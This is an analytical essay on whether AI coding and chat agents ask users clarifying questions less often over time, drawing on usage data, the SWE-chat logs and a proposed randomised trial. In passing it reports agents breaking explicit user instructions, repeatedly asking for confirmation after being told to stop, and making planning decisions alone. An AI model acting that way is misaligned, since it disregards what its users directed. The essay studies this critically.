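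### Delegation outside the chat window

In August 2025, 77% of API use followed automated patterns, compared with about half of Claude.ai use. In November, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. Businesses use the API for work such as sorting emails into predefined labels, drafting replies and processing invoices.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so each record in the sample is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A discussion of twenty exchanges would appear as twenty separate records, each with almost no back-and-forth. Claude could have asked a question in one record and received the answer in another.

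Much of this traffic also comes from programs. When a company's software sends Claude 10,000 emails to sort, no one is there to answer questions. The company decided once, when it built the system, to do without check-ins. Because a customer made that choice, it fits the user-demand explanation, but it isn't evidence that people find questions annoying. Doing without check-ins may also make tasks less likely to succeed. Claude judged 49% of the API tasks successful, against 67% on Claude.ai, and Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users benefit from being able to clarify and correct course. However, the tasks on the two platforms differ, and a model that sees only one exchange may mark unfinished work as a failure.

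The API trend reversed in February 2026. Anthropic reports that automation "decreased sharply" while augmentation rose only slightly, so more records must have fitted neither group. Claude Code is a likely reason, since by then it produced a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a coding job into many small requests, and a request to read one file or interpret one error message may not resemble any of the five types. The fall in automation is therefore weak evidence that customers had started to supervise Claude more closely.

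The growth of Claude Code is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the chat series. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. As people move work to a product built for delegation, the chat records can show less delegation even while total delegation increases.

The share of directive tasks can fall in chat while rising overall. In an invented example, people bring 1,000 tasks to the chat product, and 320 of them (32%) are directive. They then move 100 coding tasks to an agent, including 60 that had been directive in chat. That leaves 260 directive tasks out of 900 in chat, or 29%, so people appear to be delegating less. But if they hand over all 100 coding tasks completely once they are using the agent, the total is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. Anthropic hasn't published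 the combined total that would show whether this happened.

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that agents carry out. It now groups chat with Cowork, its agent for general office work, in much of its analysis. In the same report, Anthropic found that people give Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for most kinds of output.

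This shift to agents is better evidence of growing delegation than anything in the chat series, because people who open Claude Code instead of a chat window have chosen a tool that does the work itself. They may have switched because agents became good enough, and their choice doesn't show whether they would mind a question at the start. But more work now takes place in tools that users are likely to leave unattended.

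### The directive label depends on how often the model asks

The directive share has a deeper problem as a measure of what users want, because it also depends on how often the model asks questions. If Claude drafts a cover letter straight away, the conversation is directive, but if it first asks which of two previous jobs to emphasise, the labeller may classify the same request as task iteration. The share therefore rises when the model asks less, even if users' requests stay the same, so a rise is consistent with both the training explanation and the user-demand explanation.

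It is possible to work out roughly how large this effect could be. Let *h* be the share of conversations that begin with the user handing over a whole task, and *a* the share of those in which Claude asks a clarifying question. If every question takes a conversation out of the directive type, then

directive share = *h*(1 − *a*).

With *h* fixed at 45%, a fall in *a* from 40% to about 13% would lift the directive share from 27% to 39% without any change in users' behavior. But 40% is a very high asking rate for everyday chat. Even if Claude had stopped asking entirely by August, it would have needed to ask in 31% of whole-task conversations in January to produce the full rise (1 − 27/39 ≈ 0.31). That seems too high when so many requests are as simple as a translation or a haiku, so a drop in Claude's questions is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

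They could easily explain part of it. If *a* fell from 15% to 5%, the directive share would rise from 27% to about 30% with no change in what people requested. Those three points are a quarter of the rise to August but more than half of the five-point difference between January and November. The reversal could have a similar cause, since the share falls when the model asks more questions. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude asked questions in these samples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

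The quality of the model's first draft also affects the label. If the draft is good enough to use, the user doesn't come back with corrections, and a conversation that would once have counted as a feedback loop counts as directive. This affects the overall automation share less, because feedback loops also count as automation. The model's questions may also affect that share less, if the labeller treats the user's answers as feedback on a task already handed over. Automation rose from 41% in January 2025 to 44% in February 2026, a smaller change than in directive use and no bigger than the effect of switching labellers in August.

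Even if users did start delegating more, they may have done so because the model had begun asking fewer questions. People who notice that Claude never asks may start to put every detail in their opening message and expect a finished result. It is just as plausible that people stopped answering questions first, and Anthropic responded by training a model that asks fewer. The samples in the published series are two to five months apart, and new models were released in between, so the series can't show which change came first.

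Anthropic may now have the data to tell changes in users' habits from changes in the model. Since its June 2026 report, it has sampled conversations daily instead of for one week every few months. If it labelled only the user's opening message, it could see whether people were already handing over more before a new model arrived. If it also counted Claude's questions, it could check whether they dropped on the day of a release, before users' habits had time to change.

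## Coding agent records of approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic's records of Claude Code show how often Claude asks users questions, which its chat records don't. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, along with a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) from its API. Users give up permission prompts as they gain experience, but Claude still asks them questions, most often on the hardest tasks.

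### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic thinks both changes come from a switch in how people supervise. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while people on auto-approve have to watch and step in. The changes may also have more ordinary causes. Claude Code at the time required approval for each action by default, so some people may have wanted auto-approve all along and taken a while to set it up. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks.

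The curve also includes all users in early sessions but only very heavy users in later ones. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approve from their first week.

Even if the rise in auto-approve is a real change of habit, it concerns permission prompts, and an agent on auto-approve can still ask what its user meant. The rise in interruptions is also evidence against the idea that users hand over a task and leave. A person who interrupts one turn in eleven is evidently watching some of the time, so a question would take a minute of their attention and wouldn't hold up the work for long, and under those conditions the decision rule favours asking.

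By the summer of 2026, many users had gone further in removing prompts. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users made these choices themselves before auto mode became the default, so the choices are good evidence that people want fewer permission prompts.

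Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has made a similar change. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that reviews actions the product's other rules don't cover. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find a safer route without involving the user. Only about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode interrupt the user at all. These interruptions are again requests for permission, so the low figure doesn't show whether Cursor's agents ask users what they want.

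Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall needn't mean that staff had become less willing to answer questions, because Claude may have made fewer mistakes for them to correct. If answers to Claude's questions count as interventions, Claude could also have lowered the average just by asking less.

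### Longer runs, and whether new models explain them

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than this. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and varied only between 40 and 55, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

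The earlier growth showed no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doesn't attribute it to better models alone. It also points to heavy users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

The argument works against the idea that a better model lengthens turns overnight, but it is weaker if the effect is gradual. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week, and users may need several more weeks to discover what a new model can do. Steady growth over three months could therefore come from better models, growing trust, or people learning to trust a model because it is better.

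Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports turn lengths separately for each model, using Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. On Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th-percentile turn stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes for two months. On its successor, Opus 4.7, the figure started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. That brief spike looks like the jump Anthropic said was missing from its own data. Jellyfish Research thinks that users explore each new model until they learn how long they can leave it running.

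The trust explanation doesn't easily explain why turn lengths stayed flat on Opus 4.6. If people simply became more trusting with practice, their turns should have grown longer on that model too. However, the most ambitious users may have moved to Opus 4.7, which would have kept turn lengths on Opus 4.6 down.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length is also easy to shift, because only the longest thousand in a million turns determine it. A few hundred people who start running overnight jobs can double it even if everyone else works as before. A long turn also doesn't always involve much decision-making. One agent in Jellyfish Research's sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another was running a scheduled check every ten minutes.

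The decline after January supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the smooth rise does. Models didn't get worse that month, so something other than capability must have shortened the longest turns. But neither trend shows whether Claude became less willing to ask, because a 45-minute turn may have contained nothing worth asking about.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's direct evidence on questions comes from 500,000 interactive sessions, which it had Claude sort by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly, and on complex tasks Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted it.

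The study also lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop. Claude identified the reasons by reading a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stops | Share | Why users interrupt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other help with a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
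| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step by hand | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When Claude stops to offer a choice between approaches, it is usually asking a clarifying question too, since the request left the approach open. Together, these two reasons account for 48% of stops. Stopping to request a password doesn't show that Claude prefers asking to guessing, because it can't guess a password.

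Nearly a third of the interruptions in the right-hand column supply context or corrections. Claude could have asked for some of that information before it started, though the figures don't show how much.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A simpler explanation could be that complex tasks leave more decisions open. Suppose Claude has a fixed 2% chance of asking about each open decision, however uncertain it is. Its rate of asking would rise from about 4% on a simple task with two open decisions to about 10% on a complex task with five, even though Claude is no better at recognising when it needs help.

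In these results, Claude Code does ask users questions, so agents haven't stopped asking altogether. One might expect this, since Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask. But the study compares simple tasks with complex ones over a single period, so it can't show whether Claude used to ask more.

### A public record in which questions are rarer and steady

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public academic dataset that covers a longer period. It contains logs from developers who work on public software projects and had installed Entire.io, a tool that stores agent sessions alongside the code they produce. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

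In this record, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupt it more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Anthropic found instead that on complex tasks Claude asks more often than users interrupt. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising.

The results may differ partly because the studies count different things as questions. Baumann and colleagues illustrate Claude's stops to ask a question with a call to Claude Code's question tool. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn, which Anthropic's method could detect.

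Plans also complicate the count. Claude Code can present a finished plan and wait for approval before it changes any code, which would ordinarily count as a check-in. In SWE-chat, presenting such a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users interrupt 4.5% of all turns, so these cases make up about 0.7% of all turns. Counting them as stops by the agent instead of interruptions by the user would put both rates at roughly 3.8%.

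The mix of tasks also affects how often agents ask questions. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Many prompts in the record are routine requests, such as saving a set of changes, which leave little to ask about.

SWE-chat also seems to contain the only published time series of asking rates. Baumann and colleagues report that the shares of turns with agent questions, interruptions and other pushback all stayed relatively stable from January to September 2026. Timing is therefore a poor explanation for the gap with Anthropic's results, since the series begins while Anthropic was still collecting data. The series is the best available record and shows no clear fall in asking, but it starts in 2026, so a large drop in 2024 or 2025 would not appear in it.

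The steady rate is informative because users' habits were changing over the same months. Baumann and colleagues label a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer kept. Their share of sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. If people who leave the coding to an agent get fewer questions, this shift should have lowered the overall rate. But the asking rate differs by at most 0.2 percentage points between coding modes, so a 30-point rise in vibe coding can change the overall rate by at most 0.06 points.

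This counts against the mildest version of the user-demand explanation, in which an unchanged model asks less because people give it different work. It doesn't rule that version out, because vibe coding isn't quite the same as delegation. People can let the agent write every line and still direct it closely, as many of these users did. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, regardless of coding mode. A language model classified the prompts, and in a check of 100, its labels matched human judges' 79% of the time on whether a prompt contained any pushback.

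A steady rate could also hide a change in the model. Anthropic estimates, using freelance job postings for comparison, that the value of the typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. If more valuable tasks are also more complex, Claude should have been asking more often. An unchanged rate would then mean it was asking less on tasks of the same difficulty, because of training, better guesses or instructions not to ask. This is only a possibility, because the two datasets cover different people and overlap for only four months.

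SWE-chat includes only sessions that developers chose to publish, and about 16% of them come from Entire.io's own project. It contains no private company code. Sessions in which someone abandoned the agent's work entirely may also be missing, and those could be the ones in which a question from the agent would have helped most.

### What happens when agents guess

A low asking rate does little harm if the agent guesses well. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for bad guesses in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an early version of SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. After the model checked each claim against the conversation, 16,118 episodes remained.

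The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the developer had left something important out of the request. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate numbered pages. Multiplying the two shares gives about 12% of all episodes, or some 1,900, in which a clarifying question might have prevented the problem. The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and it isn't clear that a question would have helped there.

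Some of those broken instructions were requests to stop asking for confirmation. Tang and colleagues found developers who had to repeat the request because the agent kept asking. This is direct evidence of the impatience that the user-demand explanation relies on, but also evidence that agents don't always ask less in response, at least within a session.

Visible breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, and the share that involved a misread request did not grow, so visible misreadings per message must have fallen too. If agents asked no more than before, most likely they got better at guessing or people wrote clearer requests. But the conversation doesn't show a misreading when a developer quietly fixes the code instead of complaining. As people watch agents less closely, some wrong guesses will go uncounted even though they are just as common.

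### Larger tasks for Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's records of Codex, its coding and office-work agent, show a much sharper change in what people delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

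The share of users who make at least one large request can rise simply because people use a product more. Suppose that 2% of requests are for tasks of an hour or more. Someone who sends 22 requests in a month has about a 36% chance of sending at least one that large, and someone who sends 60 has a 70% chance. If use nearly tripled, that would therefore account for the whole rise in one-hour tasks, but it would have lifted the eight-hour figure only from 2.1% to about 6%. Unless Codex use per person grew far more than that, people were handing over larger tasks.

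These figures are stronger evidence than the chat records that delegation is growing, but they don't establish why. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* links the change to Codex's improving ability to work independently for long periods, so people may have delegated more because the agent could do more. If Codex behaves as Claude Code does in Anthropic's study, larger tasks should also give it more to ask about.

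The biggest requests also tend to come first. Johnston and colleagues found that the opening request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. Users seem to begin with the broad task and then send narrower corrections. An agent therefore has the most to clarify just after the user has typed the opening request.

Data from Cursor suggest that some back-and-forth helps even with agents built to work in the background. Its cloud agents run on remote machines, so people can close their laptops while the agents work. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations led to a proposed code change, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more turns. Developers accepted 67% of the proposed changes from the shortest conversations and 59% of those from the longest. Based on these figures, about 22% of one-turn conversations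 and at least 47% of the longest ones ended in accepted code.

The agents' most productive conversations are ones in which the user comes back after the first instruction. This doesn't mean that more questions would raise the success rate, since some conversations are short because the user gave up after a poor first attempt.

### Runs with nobody there to answer

All of Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's questions come from interactive sessions, in which a person types requests and reads the replies. Its estimates of task value also come from interactive sessions, about 400,000 of them. Baumann and colleagues removed data that seemed to come from bots. These choices make sense for studying how people and agents work together, but they exclude the runs in which an agent has the least reason to ask questions, because nobody would answer.

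The API sample gives some idea of how common such runs are. Anthropic estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, based on Claude's judgement of each call's context. Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that no human was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so at least 27% of calls had no human involved. Because the sample counts actions rather than tasks, agents that take many steps weigh more heavily.

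Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant more independence. Claude Code also asks the most questions on complex tasks. An agent is therefore more likely to have no one available on the tasks where it has the most reason to consult someone.

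Many long runs in nominally interactive products may be unattended too. Jellyfish Research found that humans were active at most 30% of the time in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. The difference is partly because a few minutes of typing make up a smaller share of a longer turn. But some companies also leave agents alone on purpose. According to Anthropic, Nuro runs research agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode and reviews their proposed changes in the morning.

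Running several agents at once has a similar effect, because a person can't watch all of them. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI staff who used Codex in one week of June 2026 had five or more agents working at the same time at some point that week. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time that week. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well, so their habits may show where other users are heading or may simply be atypical.

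How long an agent works alone also depends on which product a person opens. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared sessions on two Perplexity products that began with nearly identical requests. Computer, the company's agent, worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, and Search, its answer engine, for 33 seconds. Because the requests were so similar, differences in the task can't easily explain the nearly fifty-fold gap. People who choose Computer may want more done, though. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* also points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity.

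A shift towards unattended work could lower the overall asking rate without changing the rate in interactive records. Suppose that agents ask in 3% of interactive turns and never in unattended ones. If unattended turns grow from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall rate falls from 2.7% to 1.8%, while a study of interactive sessions still finds 3%. The 10% and 40% shares are invented, because Anthropic's estimate for its API counts tool calls instead of turns and covers only one period. In this example, the whole fall would come from users, or the businesses that set up the runs, changing where they use the model, since the model behaves the same throughout.

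## Comparisons in which the model stays the same and the user or product differs

If users' habits affect how independently an agent works, the same model should work differently for different people and in different products. Two studies Anthropic published in June 2026 come close to testing this. One compares Claude Code with Anthropic's other products, and the other compares experts with novices inside Claude Code. The differences were large in both, and part of each remains when the model is roughly the same. But in both studies people chose their own products and tasks, and the differences are in how much Claude decides or does, not in how often it asks.

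### The same kinds of work in chat and in Claude Code

For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced, such as a blog post, a script or a translation. A Claude model rated how much decision-making each user left to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Ratings were higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (pooled) for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and for scripts and code snippets it was 0.53.

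The gap of 0.37 between products on the five-point scale is large compared with the difference between two kinds of request in Appel and colleagues' chat sample from November 2025. Requests for help with software and with everyday life both averaged about 3.5, close to the overall average of 3.4.

About a third of the gap comes from people using Claude Code to make different things. Claude has more to decide when it builds a website than when it translates a document, so a product used more for building websites will score higher even if people delegate no more on either task. Anthropic attributes the other two thirds, about 0.25 points, to people delegating more on the same tasks. Its main example is blog posts and articles. People make similar requests for these in Claude Code as in chat and Cowork, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while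 the median Claude Code session contains one human prompt.

So in at least half of those Claude Code sessions, the user typed one request and nothing else. But the 13 rounds in chat may include few questions from Claude. A user who asks for a shorter introduction, then a new title, then a friendlier tone adds three rounds without Claude asking anything.

People may also delegate more to a model they think is better. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model family, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations on Sonnet, a less capable family, the gap between products was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

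Anthropic made the two adjustments separately, however, and the gap would probably be smaller if it had made both at once. Allowing for different outputs takes about 0.12 points off the 0.37-point gap, and looking only at Sonnet takes off 0.11. Together, the adjustments would leave a gap of about 0.14 points if they remove entirely different parts of it, or about 0.25 if they remove the same part.

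### What else differs between the products

"Sonnet" can cover several versions. Anthropic's November 2025 sample came mostly from Sonnet 4.5, while programmers in the user study for *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. If Claude Code users moved to newer versions sooner than chat users, part of the 0.26-point gap comes from differences between models. The products may also use different levels of reasoning effort, which can change how often an agent asks questions even within the same version.

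The people who use each product also differ. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions, and found that those who used Claude Code for a larger share of their sessions thought AI could do more of their work on its own. Women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations, and women tended to use Claude more iteratively. People who open Claude Code may therefore already be more willing to hand over work, and some of them might have sent only a single prompt in chat as well.

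This kind of self-selection is compatible with the user-demand explanation. If people who dislike discussion pick the tool that involves less of it, their preferences are shaping how agents work. But self-selection would mean that Claude Code attracts people who already delegate without making anyone delegate more, so someone who moved there from chat might keep discussing each draft.

Claude Code also gives the model more information, because it can read the files in a project and loads background about the project when a session starts. Someone who keeps a blog in a folder can ask for a new post, and Claude can copy the length, tone and format of the old ones. In chat, the same person might need several rounds to explain these. They would need fewer rounds in Claude Code even if they didn't mind being consulted.

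The products' own instructions also differ, and some settings, such as auto mode, discourage questions. Such an instruction affects every user, including those who would have welcomed a question. It may reflect what most customers want, but the comparison can't show that.

The autonomy rating may also be too high for Claude Code. Appel and colleagues checked their ratings of chat against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and are confident only that the ratings get the direction of a difference right. In Claude Code transcripts, Claude often acts for a long time without a message from the user, which could raise the rating even if the user made all the important decisions in the opening request.

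Even a comparison that used exactly one version of Claude wouldn't rule out training as an explanation. During reinforcement learning, a model may practise coding with tools like those in Claude Code and with no user to answer its questions. It could learn not to ask when it has those tools but still ask in chat. The same weights would then produce fewer questions in Claude Code, even if neither the users nor the instructions discouraged them. If the model is the same, something outside the weights must trigger the difference, but the model may have learned in training to respond to it that way.

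### Who makes the decisions in a Claude Code session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) avoids some of these problems by studying one product. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

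Few people would want to be asked which file to edit, so Claude's large share of the execution decisions doesn't indicate that check-ins are missing. Its 30% share of the planning decisions is more concerning. For example, whether the Requests library should drop old versions of urllib3 is a planning decision, and the agent in that demonstration made it alone.

But the 30% includes both decisions that users deliberately left to Claude and ones they never knew about. The users' 70% is also mixed, because a user can make a decision in the opening request, in answer to a question from Claude, or by correcting finished work. If Claude asked fewer questions and people wrote more detailed requests to compensate, the users' share could stay at 70%.

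Anthropic also counted the actions Claude takes after each prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and found an average of about 10. Claude took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself. People who leave more of the planning to Claude get longer runs, as the user-demand explanation predicts. But larger tasks could also produce this pattern, since they involve more planning and more steps.

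Actions per prompt doesn't reliably measure how often Claude asks questions, because a question affects the count differently depending on how Claude asks it. Suppose a job takes 12 actions. If Claude stops halfway and types a question, the user's reply is a new prompt, and the average falls to six. If Claude asks the same question through Claude Code's question tool, it can receive the answer and carry on. Baumann and colleagues note that using the tool doesn't end a turn in their public logs. If Anthropic counts prompts in the same way, the average stays at about 12. An impatient user who interrupts with a correction after six actions would also halve the average, even if Claude asked nothing.

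### Why experts set off longer runs

A typical novice's prompt leads Claude to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for a typical expert's. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the specific task on a five-point scale, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

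Experts may bring work that takes more steps, so Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. After this adjustment, each higher level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. An expert is four levels above a novice, so an expert's prompt would set off about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). That would raise a novice's five actions to about seven, compared with 12 in the raw data. Most of the raw difference is therefore associated with the factors Anthropic adjusted for, although the calculation is rough because the gaps between levels may not be equal.

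Model family, like the label "Sonnet", can include several versions, so matching on it doesn't guarantee the same model. Adjusting for the month helps, because fewer versions are in common use in any one month than over the whole period. The product also changed over those seven months, and users can add their own instructions, so even within Claude Code the model doesn't always work under the same conditions.

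The remaining 9% per step could mean that experts want less consultation. They may know what they would accept, trust themselves to spot mistakes afterwards, and find questions a nuisance. Claude might infer this from a brisk request, or experts might tell it to proceed without asking. If so, Claude would guess at things it would have asked a novice about.

Alternatively, experts may specify tasks well enough that Claude has less to ask. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who is new to Python but spells out the reconciliation rules the script has to apply. Claude can work on that request for a long time without guessing at the rules. The accountant hasn't given up any control, and a question about the rules would waste time.

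The evidence leans towards better specification, partly because of how Anthropic measured expertise. The rating depends on how precise a user's instructions are, which checks the user requests, and which of the two more often corrects the other. People who write precise requests therefore count as more expert by definition, and it would be surprising if Claude didn't get further on their prompts.

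Session results also suggest that Claude has less to guess when it works with experts. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustments, 15% of novices' sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate or more expert users. If experts merely had less patience for questions, Claude would guess more often in their sessions, which we would expect to hurt their results. But experts can also notice and correct Claude's wrong guesses, so their higher success rate doesn't prove that Claude had less to guess.

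The public logs offer some evidence about expert users. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal but makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. Even when the agent wrote virtually all the code, 36.7% of sessions were of this type. These users clearly care about the details, so they are unlikely to want an agent that just finishes. But they may find it easier to correct a draft than to answer questions in advance. The labels, which a model assigned, are only moderately reliable, since they matched human judgments in 69 of 100 sessions.

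Anthropic could learn more by comparing sessions from the same person. An accounting expert who is new to Python presumably dislikes interruptions about equally in both. If Claude takes longer runs on that person's accounting tasks than on their Python tasks, a general dislike of questions can't be the reason. Anthropic's regression accounts for the similarity between one person's sessions, but only when calculating how uncertain the estimate is. The sample has just 1.7 sessions per person on average, so the comparison would have to rely on the minority who appear several times.

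People with hundreds of sessions use auto-approve more, but that doesn't settle the question either, because they have experience with Claude Code and not necessarily with the task.

### A randomised test

To separate these explanations, researchers need to randomly assign people to different ways of working. Existing studies contain parts of such a trial. In the user study for *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, each participant did one programming task with Claude Code and another with Aporia, an experimental coding assistant running on the same model. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks. Because participants didn't choose their tool, a difference between the two can't come from different people preferring each one. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) compares models working alone with the same models inside a coding agent's software, and keeps the other conditions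 fixed.

Researchers could test user demand by giving several hundred people the same jobs, such as writing a blog post for a small company. Each person would receive private details that Claude can't work out, such as who the post is for and what it mustn't mention, and would write the request in their own words. The researchers would randomly assign people to chat or Claude Code, and separately tell half of each group to stay at the keyboard and half to leave for an hour. Everyone would use the same version of Claude at the same reasoning effort. The researchers would count Claude's questions, whether typed or sent through a tool, and check how often it got the private details wrong.

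If Claude asked fewer questions of people who were about to leave, their plans must have affected its behaviour, most likely through what they wrote. The researchers could then count the details missing from each request. Claude would have had less to ask if the people leaving had written fuller requests, but if their requests left out just as much as the others, it would be responding to signs that they didn't want to be consulted.

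A difference between chat and Claude Code would need a further step, because the product may change what people write as well as how Claude responds. The researchers could take the opening requests from both groups and send each one to Claude in both set-ups. The results might look like this (the rates are invented):

| Share of requests that lead to a question | Claude set up as in chat | Claude set up as in Claude Code |
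|---|---|---|
| Requests people wrote in chat | 30% | 18% |
| Requests people wrote in Claude Code | 24% | 12% |

Claude's asking rate is 18 percentage points lower with people using Claude Code than with people using chat. Moving the same requests between the two set-ups shows that the set-up accounts for 12 of those points, and the way people write in Claude Code accounts for the other six. The researchers could then change the tools and the instructions separately to see which produces the 12 points. If the tools alone stopped Claude from asking about details that no file contained, the most likely cause would be a habit learned in training.

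A third group of users could choose their own product. If those who chose Claude Code got fewer questions than those the researchers assigned to it, part of the gap in ordinary usage records would come from differences between the products' users.

The same method would work for testing the effect of expertise. Researchers could collect requests from experts and novices, then edit them so that both leave out the same details. If Claude asked both groups about those details equally often, experts' longer runs would come from specifying their tasks better. If it still asked experts less, it would be responding to something else in how they write, such as a tone that suggests they don't want questions. Researchers would need to count experts who write "don't ask me anything" separately, since Claude would be following an instruction in those cases.

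Researchers would have to make the tasks deliberately vague, or the trial would need to be very large. Claude Code asks in about 3% of turns in Baumann and colleagues' logs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 turns in each group, and more if each person contributed several turns. If the tasks were vague enough for Claude to ask in 40% of them, researchers would need only about 350 tasks in each group to detect a fall to 30%.

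Researchers should also ask participants whether they minded the questions, because people who act as if they want no interruptions may still welcome one. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions were more satisfied than people who were asked none, though they didn't rate its responses as significantly more useful.

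## Workplace studies of what it costs to answer an agent

A person who runs one agent can usually spare a minute for its question, but someone who runs ten has less time for each and more reason to want agents that don't ask. Many of Anthropic's staff now work with several agents, and Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied them in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They conclude that human attention has become the main limit on what agents produce.

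### Six agent-hours for every employee-hour

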